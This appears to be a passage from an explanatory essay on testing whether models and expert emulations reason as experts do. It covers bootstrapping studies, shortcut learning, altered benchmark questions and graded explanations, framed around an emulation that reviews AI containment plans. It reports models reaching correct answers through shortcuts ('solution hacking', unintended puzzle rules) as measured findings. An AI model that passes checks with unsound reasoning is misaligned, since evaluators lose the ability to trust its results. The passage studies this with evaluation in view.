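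Hoffman's colleague Leonard Rorer tested how closely a weighted sum can match judgments reached by other kinds of reasoning. For *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a paper he presented in 1971, he programmed a computer to judge applicants by 11 known rules, most of which were not sums. Each applicant had three scores from 0 to 3. One rule multiplied two of the scores, yet a weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.88 with its judgments. A researcher who saw only those judgments would probably have concluded that the computer was using a weighted sum.

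Another of Rorer's rules gave each applicant the lowest of their three scores. Ruth reviews safety plans in much the same way, since a hostile system needs only one gap. Over all 64 combinations of scores, the best weighted sum correlates about 0.75 with this rule. But the sum gives the same total to a plan that scores 2, 2 and 2 as to one that scores 3, 3 and 0, while Ruth would rate the first plan 2 and the second 0. As Rorer noted, widely different rules agree about applicants whose scores are consistently high or consistently low, and disagree when the scores conflict. An archive with few cases of conflicting scores would therefore give little basis for choosing between rules.

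### Why a model can beat the clinician it imitates

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), the most influential comparison, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's profile of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Clinicians believed that telling psychotic from neurotic patients depended on the pattern of the whole profile, and that adding up single scores would be a poor substitute. Lewis Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the sums with the patients' actual diagnoses.

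He measured accuracy by *validity*, the correlation between a set of judgements and the diagnoses. The typical clinician had a validity of 0.28, and the typical clinician's model had a validity of 0.31. The models were fitted only to the clinicians' own ratings, yet 86% of them were more accurate than the clinician they imitated. Both validities are low, and the gain is small and varied from place to place. The models were more accurate in five of the seven groups of patients, but in one group of 181 the clinicians' validity was higher by 0.067.

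Goldberg explained the result with an equation that has four ingredients, given here with their values for the typical clinician:

- Rₑ = 0.46 is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores. It measures how far any such sum could succeed.
- Rₛ = 0.77 is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the clinician's own model.
- G = 0.68 is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. It measures how well the clinician's weighting suits the task.
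- C = 0.08 is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained in the ratings and in the diagnoses. A positive value means that the clinician picked up something true that a weighted sum misses.

The clinician's validity is G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²). The model follows its own weights perfectly and has nothing left over, so its validity is simply G × Rₑ. Subtracting one from the other gives the model's advantage:

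G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

With the clinicians' figures, this is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.072 − 0.046, or about 0.03.

The 0.072 is what the model gains by applying the clinician's weights the same way every time. Clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. The 0.046 is what the model loses by leaving out any valid judgement that a weighted sum can't capture. C was above zero, so the clinicians did have some such judgement, but it was mixed with much more variation that had no bearing on the diagnosis, and discarding both was a net improvement. Some of the discarded variation may have been consistent but mistaken pattern-reading, because Rₛ counts everything that a weighted sum misses and doesn't distinguish consistent mistakes from inconsistency.

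Averaging the clinicians' ratings reversed the result. The mean rating of all 29 had a validity of 0.35, and a model of that mean had a validity of 0.33. Individual lapses largely cancel out in an average, so the panel's Rₛ was 0.89 and the model had little inconsistency left to remove. Valid insights that several clinicians share survive averaging, and C rose to 0.13. The same equation gives a gain of 0.036 from removing inconsistency and a loss of 0.052 from discarding those insights. A weighted sum is therefore a good replacement for one erratic judge, but it can discard valid insights when the judgements are already steady.

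Goldberg also checked that the models had not simply fitted quirks of the cases used to build them. When he built each model on half the patients and tested it on the other half, the model beat the clinician in 86% of comparisons. The figure was 79% for models built on a seventh of the patients and 72% for models built on a tenth (86 patients).

These results give reason to doubt that an emulation should match its expert as closely as possible. An exact copy of the typical clinician, lapses included, would have a validity of 0.28. The model does better because it departs from the clinician, but a measure of verdict agreement would count each departure as an error.

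### How much the weights matter

Psychologists call the practice of replacing judges with models of themselves *bootstrapping*, which has nothing to do with the statistical resampling method of the same name. Goldberg's explanation suggests that the model distils the expert's policy and removes the noise. Robyn Dawes, who coined the term, doubted that the policy was worth distilling. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared models of judges with sums whose weights he and Bernard Corrigan had drawn at random, keeping only the sign of each weight so that every cue counted in the sensible direction. They generated 10,000 random models for each task, and also tried giving all the cues equal weight. The average validities were:

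| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from MMPI profiles | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same kind of grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
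| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges' own weights in every task, and the judges' weights clearly beat random weights only in the last task. In that task, the true values came from multiplying an ellipse's features together in pairs, yet a simple sum of the features still did very well.

A statistical model can predict an expert's judgments without weighing the cues as the expert does, because very different weights can produce similar rankings. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y still correlates 0.80 with 2X + Y, and the correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise together. Once someone has chosen good cues and given each weight the correct sign, the exact weights make little difference. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. He cited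 a study in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded on each slide did.

For an emulation, choosing cues and combining them are separate parts of reasoning, though people often treat them as one. In these studies, the model could ignore an expert's weights and steps with little loss of accuracy, but it relied entirely on people to supply the right cues. Ruth's emulation goes wrong in its choice of cues, and if its only cue is the proof, no set of weights would fix it.

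Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the experts did better than the models of their judgments. Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to pick out the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. Goldberg then showed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were modeling. Simply comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly, better than either the officers or their models.

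Larger reviews confirm the effect and show that it is usually modest. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that modelling a judge slightly improves the judgements under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 task settings, many of them laboratory exercises, and found a mean validity of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, because people rarely get either in practice. Models outperformed judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the uncertainty range for experts included zero. There is therefore stronger evidence that a weighted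 sum can substitute for an expert than that it improves on one.

### What experts can report about their own judgement

Other researchers tried to follow the reasoning directly. Benjamin Kleinmuntz had clinical psychologists and neurologists think aloud into a tape recorder while they made diagnoses, and turned the recordings into computer programs. Unlike Hoffman's formula, the programs were complex branching sequences in which the answer to one question determined the next.

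In 1979 Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz compared regression models with models built from thinking-aloud protocols. They argued that both can describe the same judgement at different levels of detail. A protocol shows how a judge deals with conflicting cues in each case, while a regression weight summarises the outcome over many cases. On this view the formula is a coarse account of the branching process rather than a false one. Rorer's simulations only partly support the argument, since weighted sums generally fitted closely but he singled out branching rules as the exception.

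The coarseness matters because experts often claim to do something more complicated than adding. Pieter Koele made this observation at a 2002 meeting on medical judgement, according to the Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis*. Another criticism in the report is that most methods in the field record judgement as an outcome and not as a process. If a formula predicts such an expert well, the expert may be overrating the complexity of their own thinking, or the formula may be too coarse to detect that complexity.

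One of Hoffman's cases suggests that experts may overrate the complexity of their own judgments. Psychologist D, a counselling psychologist, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In a long interview, D said that some scores mattered only in pairs and most mattered only when they were extreme. Hoffman's model with those pairs and extremes correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated 0.91. D had also overestimated the importance of both pairs. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he called this conclusion perhaps reckless because it rested on one person.

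Hoffman compared judges' stated and actual reasoning more systematically by asking them to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance. Two judges rated intelligence, and the one whose ratings the formula predicted almost perfectly described the weights less accurately than the other. Rorer reported that in most cases the linear model predicts a judge's decisions better than the judge can. In *Ingredients of intuitive regression*, Gray (1979) described the evidence as conflicting but leaning towards the view that people predict uncertain events better than they can explain how they do it.

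Part of the gap may come from the method. Regression picks the weights that fit best, so on the cases used for fitting, those weights must do at least as well as any the judge names. And a mismatch counts against the judge's account only if the fitted weights show what the judge used, which the suppressor example puts in doubt. Even so, the findings point to a risk in building an emulation of Ruth by asking her how she decides. Her account might identify the right cues, as Dawes would expect, but misstate how much each one affects her decisions.

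### Fixed cues, similar cases and the broken leg

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout propose a "golden rule of predictive modelling". When formulas and human experts use the same evidence to make social predictions, the formulas are at least as reliable and typically more so. Researchers can easily limit both to the same evidence in an experiment, because they decide what the evidence is. Hoffman defended this restriction, arguing that nobody can study how clinicians combine information without knowing what information they have. But it also excludes the skill Dawes thought experts were best at, knowing what to look for.

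The model's advantage shrank when judges had to find the cues for themselves, as they do in most real work. Karelaia and Hogarth report that C, the part of a judge's accuracy that the formula misses, averaged 0.13 in those settings and 0.03 where researchers supplied the cues. They take this as a sign that the judges were using information the researchers had left out. A formula for reviewing safety plans would also miss whatever its makers left out. They might code whether each plan has a proof, an isolated machine and an outside reviewer, and Ruth might reject a plan because of something they didn't code.

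Goldberg's test on held-out patients addresses neither this problem nor a change in the population. He divided the profiles by taking every second one, every third one and so on, so each model was tested only on cases like those it was trained on, from the same hospitals. Dawes's argument for simple weights also assumes that each cue keeps the same meaning. Rorer and his colleagues spent more than ten years looking for plausible cues that reverse their meaning, and their only good examples came from the stock market, where heavy trading is supposed to be a good sign when prices are rising and a bad sign when they are falling. Such cues may be rare in student admissions, but proofs in safety plans could reverse their meaning in the same way.

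Paul Meehl's 1954 book began the long comparison of clinical with statistical prediction and favored statistics, but Meehl also supplied the best-known exception. In his example, described in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the movies, but the clinician knows that the person has just broken a leg. The formula has no cue for broken legs, so the clinician should overrule it. Adding the cue may not help, because hardly anyone in the records will have had a broken leg and regression cannot estimate a weight from a handful of cases. The usual measures of success would not reveal the gap either. If such a fact decides one case in a thousand, a formula that always misses it can still be right 99.9% of the time. That accuracy is good enough for predicting trips to the movies, but not for approving plans to contain an AI system if the one plan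 the formula misjudges fails.

In practice, people tend to see broken-leg exceptions too often. Rorer cites a 1966 review by Jack Sawyer in which human judges did worse than the formula even when they could see its prediction and adjust it. Dawes adds that exceptions do harm that is easy to miss. An admissions committee that takes a student with a low score for a special talent must turn away a student with a higher score, who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked for it.

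A good override therefore needs a better basis than a feeling that the case is special. The broken leg qualifies because anyone can see how it interferes with going to the movies. People usually have to get to a cinema, and this person can't easily do so. The formula's weights reflect which people go to the movies but not how they get there, so the formula can't be used to pick out the broken leg as relevant among all the other facts it leaves out.

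## Tests that alter familiar questions

The makers of Ruth's emulation can find out whether it relies on proofs by writing some plans that have a flawless proof but fail in the worst case, and others that have no proof but survive it. An emulation that only looked for a proof would get all of these plans wrong, while one that used Ruth's rule would do as well on them as on the old plans.

The size of the drop in accuracy also indicates how often the emulation relies on the proof. If it goes by the proof on a fraction s of plans and by the worst case on the rest, it is right about every plan on which the two rules agree and about a fraction 1 − s of the plans on which they conflict, so its accuracy drops by s. The test must include both unsafe plans with a proof and safe plans without one, because an emulation that rejected everything would be right about all the unsafe plans. The new plans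 must also resemble the old ones in other respects, or the drop could have another cause.

### Sentences that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this design on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. But that assumption gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

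The rule works well on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs from crowd workers. In its training set, 2,158 pairs fit the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could keep the rule and add an exception for negation.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 new sentence pairs, a test set they called HANS. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first. Some pairs also fit a narrower version of the rule, because the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete clause within it. The first sentence implies the second in half of the pairs, so guessing scores 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it scored between 95% and 99% where the rule gives the right answer, and between 4% and 16% where it gives the wrong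 one. BERT misjudged every pair in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first.

The altered questions in any such test may be unnatural or simply harder. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, but BERT fell far below that. The researchers also gave a sample of HANS to people. After they discarded the 105 crowd workers who had failed simple check questions, the remaining 95 averaged 76%. Other researchers had reported 92% for crowd workers on MNLI. HANS is therefore harder for people too, but the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. Without these human results, it would be hard to tell how much of BERT's failure came from strange sentences.

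When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they retrained it with some types of pair left out. In one run, the training data included pairs in which a passive first sentence does not imply the second, but none in which it does. BERT scored 0% on the missing type, which it had always got right before the retraining. It had probably learned to answer "not implied" whenever the first sentence was passive, which is another shortcut.

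*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, with ordinary training, still scores about 10% on sentence pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised the score to 54%, barely better than guessing, and the result varied widely between runs.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested larger models by removing the nouns from the sentence pairs, which takes away much of what there is to reason about. GPT-4o still kept 56% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. The raw drop in accuracy can overstate the effect, because without nouns GPT-4o also gave its most frequent answer 65% of the time instead of 38%. Correcting for this habit reduced the measured drop from 28.2 points to 20.9.

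### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much the pneumonia classifier described earlier relied on recognising the hospital. They reported performance as the *AUC*, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

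Researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. When tested on one hospital's X-rays at a time, where this cue is useless, the network scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

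Indiana differs from the other two places in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also varied the cue directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
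| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did equally well on X-rays from the original hospitals and from Indiana when the hospital was no help in predicting pneumonia, but when the hospital was a strong predictor, it did better on the original hospitals' X-rays and worse on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, anyone choosing among these networks by their scores on held-out X-rays from the original hospitals would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

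Removing the cue would be difficult. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, and most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

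A test at a new hospital also won't reveal a shortcut that works at both the old hospital and the new one. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so a network that recognised portable scans might do well in many places without detecting the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding cues and failed at new hospitals. They warned that even a good result on outside data would not show that a network was using signs of disease.

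Researchers can also examine the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive cases from negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test does not show whether a diagnostic model uses the shortcuts it finds.

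### Exam questions without the right answer

Language models now do so well on medical exams that several groups have altered the exams. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions of each question, reasoning step by step.

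| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives the same three drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o but matches them to the models differently. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

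Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both. But the original question only requires picking the best option, while the altered version also requires deciding that the best remaining option is not good enough. The clinician's check established the right answers, but the study had no human control like the one for HANS, so it doesn't show how often doctors would find them. Unlike BERT, the six models all stayed at or above chance, so greater difficulty could explain part of the drop.

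A later study found another partial explanation, that models tend to choose an answer even when every option is wrong. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models that they could abstain. GPT-5.4 still picked a wrong option 64% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 81% of the time. Adding a prompt that encouraged abstaining when uncertain lowered the average error rate across the five models from about 70% to 48%. Four models lost only about one point of accuracy on intact questions, while the fifth, Grok 3, improved the most but lost more accuracy. The prompt adds no medical knowledge, so many of the original errors must have come from a tendency to always answer. The remaining errors could come from a stronger form of that tendency or from a failure to recognize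 that the options are wrong.

Better controls can separate some of these explanations. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests models on medical images. It first adds a "none" option alongside the right answer, then replaces the right answer with "none". A drop in accuracy in the first version shows that the extra option is a distraction. *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can predict how conversations will develop, and checks whether they choose "none" whenever they are confused. Mistral Nemo chose "none" in 73–86% of cases where it was the right answer and in only 4–11% where it was wrong, so confusion cannot explain most of its correct choices.

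Overall accuracy also depends on how many questions have "none" as the right answer. If that fraction is r, overall accuracy is r times the accuracy on those questions plus (1 − r) times the accuracy on the others. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that some models scored 19 to 37 points higher on the "none" questions than on the others. Such models can move up a ranking when r increases, without answering any question differently.

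A drop in accuracy between two different sets of questions is harder to interpret than a drop on altered versions of the same questions. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, found that GPT-6 Sol answered 99.4% of 172 rheumatology exam questions correctly but picked the right diagnosis in 76.9% of 52 case descriptions. The case descriptions listed 5 to 18 possible diagnoses, while the exam questions had four or five options, so the cases may simply have been harder.

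### Making questions easier, or changing only the wording

Altered questions may be harder than the originals, so researchers can instead make changes that should make them easier. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on medical questions about images without showing them the images. GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly. The researchers then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should help anyone who understands the question. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. It had probably scored above chance before because the combinations of questions and options were familiar.

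The effect of removing the options altogether is harder to interpret, because it makes guessing much less useful and takes away information that would help a doctor too. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that two MedGemma models, which are specialised for medicine, lost 40.0 and 37.6 points without the options, more than any other model tested. The study also tested whether models could reconstruct the questions, a sign that they had seen them in training. With the options, models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Without them, the scores were 62.9% and 48.4%, so the gap roughly doubled. Multiple-choice scores alone would therefore understate how much better models do on questions they may have seen before.

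In at least one careful test of current models, accuracy did not depend noticeably on how the patient spoke. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, very polite, dialectal and medically well informed, while keeping the clinical facts the same. Across the styles in Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.1%, and Claude Fable 5.2's between 97.5% and 98.2%.

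Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, so Xia decided in advance how small a difference would count as negligible. The models answered each version three times, which showed how much their answers varied when nothing had changed. Beyond this ordinary variation, changing the style altered the similarity between answers by at most 0.016 on average, within the limit of 0.05. The evidence on accuracy is slightly weaker because the uncertainty ranges for two of the five main models extended a little beyond the limit of 3 points.

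When Xia counted the standard medical terms in the answers, the unusual styles seemed to lose 6.85 points of information, but the models had repeated the patients' own words instead. Xia's result also applies only to complete records given to a model all at once. In a conversation, a patient's style can change what the model asks next, and Omar and colleagues reported in 2026 that it changed the advice.

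### Orbits and forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) kept the subject the same but changed the task. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws give the same predictions, but they also explain the orbits and can be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

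Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends on its *state*, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. To test whether the network had learned to use the state, the researchers made 100 small data sets, each based on a different simple function of it. They trained a separate copy of the network on each data set and examined its answers for other orbits. If the network had organised its knowledge around the state, the copies would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

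The researchers also tested whether the network could predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

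As a control, they gave the true states to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The task was therefore possible given the right information in the right form, although this method received the states directly, while the network had to work them out from positions.

A small test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor results. Each model was given 10 of the 450 forces in each of five solar systems and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so a model capable of using Newton's law could still fail by not recognising that it applied. The models are several generations old.

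The failure on forces does not show what the network had learned in place of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues found a clue in similar networks that they had trained on the board game Othello. When they retrained these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, which was their original task.

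In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) extended the orbit tests to the network's internal activity. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had only partly learned which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added some noise in training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then checked how accurately they could read different quantities from its activity. With 100 past positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the shape less well.

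A network can represent Newton's forces if its design favours them. But networks given a longer history, which seemed to fit ellipses as Kepler did, predicted orbits more accurately. Choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing one that represented forces less well. The evidence about which method a network used is indirect, because a quantity can be read from inside a network that doesn't use it.

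Altering questions can thus show that a system depends on a cue, if controls rule out other causes, but other methods are needed to find out what it does without the cue. Passing such a test is also limited evidence about a system's reasoning. In *RealFin* (2026), several models chose "none of the above" on more than 85% of the finance questions where it was right, but only 8–30% of their explanations supported the choice. Similarly, if Ruth's emulation stopped relying on proofs, it might start recognising research groups by their phrasing, and a test built around proofs would not reveal this.

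Each of these tests also requires knowing the right answer to the altered question. McCoy and colleagues built the answers into their templates, the answers for the orbits came from Newton's law, and a clinician confirmed those for the medical exam. Ruth could provide the answers for altered versions of plans she understands, but the makers have no familiar question to alter for a kind of plan she has never considered.

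## Grading the reasoning behind correct answers

The makers of an emulation can also have it write out its reasons and ask the expert to grade them. Ruth may be able to tell a sound argument from a bad one even for a kind of plan she has never reviewed. But she has to notice the flaws, and her grades measure the emulation's actual reasoning only if the written reasons are the ones that produced its verdict.

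### Right diagnoses with flawed explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They told it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the cases in their own fields. They then graded each part of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's answer and explanation in front of them.

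GPT-4V chose the right answer in 81.6% of cases, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference material, a difference that chance could explain. With reference material, the physicians scored 95.2%. But the physicians found flaws in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct responses. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct responses, the reasoning in 12.4%, and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to attribute two skin lesions, shown from different angles, to the same disease. In another, it correctly identified an eye condition but gave no sound reason to exclude a similar one with a quite different cause.

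If only the correct answers with no detected flaw counted, GPT-4V's score would fall from 81.6% to about 53%. Nobody graded the physicians' explanations, so their score might have fallen too. Many of the flaws may have been small. The guidelines described "incorrect" reasoning as leading to a wrong conclusion, so flawed reasoning behind a right answer should mostly have been graded "partially correct", which covered skipped steps and minor slips. A mistake in describing an image also might not have affected the choice of answer.

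### Puzzle rules that fit the examples

Puzzles make it easier to see what a different rule does. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for both the resulting grid and the rule. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits standing for colours.

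In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example even though the colour numbers were arbitrary, but it gave the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second smallest of the colour numbers that appeared least often, which happened to be right. Beger and colleagues called such rules "correct-unintended" and used "incorrect" only for rules that did not fit the examples.

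OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right in the text version when it could also run code, and people in an earlier study got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended, which is unlikely, the human share would have been about 26%, close to o3's. People also worked from pictures, so they couldn't misuse the numbers that stand for colours in the text version. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on that version. They challenge the assumption, common in earlier work on these puzzles, that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction.

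When the models worked from images, their scores collapsed and the mismatch went the other way.

| Model, with code tools | Correct grids, text | Share of those without the intended rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule found, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

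All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size from the picture. Comparing only verdicts can therefore underestimate how well the reasoning matches, as well as overestimate it. An emulation might apply Ruth's worst-case test faithfully and still reach the wrong verdict because it misread a diagram in the plan.

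These models date from 2025, and they did not always solve a puzzle the same way. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single graded explanation is therefore only one sample of how a model might reason about a question.

### Forbidding shortcuts on hard science problems

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied newer models on problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define *solution hacking* as reaching the right answer through a shortcut that does not establish it, in place of an essential step the problem was meant to test. A model might recall a plausible formula and check only that it fits the given facts, or see a pattern in a few cases and assume it continues. A solution can differ from the official one without being a hack. For example,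 trying out candidates is legitimate if the solver shows that no others are possible.

Experts with doctorates in the three subjects labelled 300 solutions. The researchers used these labels to calibrate a panel of three AI judges, which then examined thousands more. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These are percentages of all solutions, although only solutions with right answers can meet the definition. The two harder sets also included solutions from weaker models, which the textbook set left out. Counting only the strongest current version in each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

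Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems, the share the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1. Factors other than difficulty also affect the share. PHYBench is one of the hardest sets, but the panel flagged only 16% of its solutions, compared with 42% for the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a symbolic formula is harder to guess and check than a whole number.

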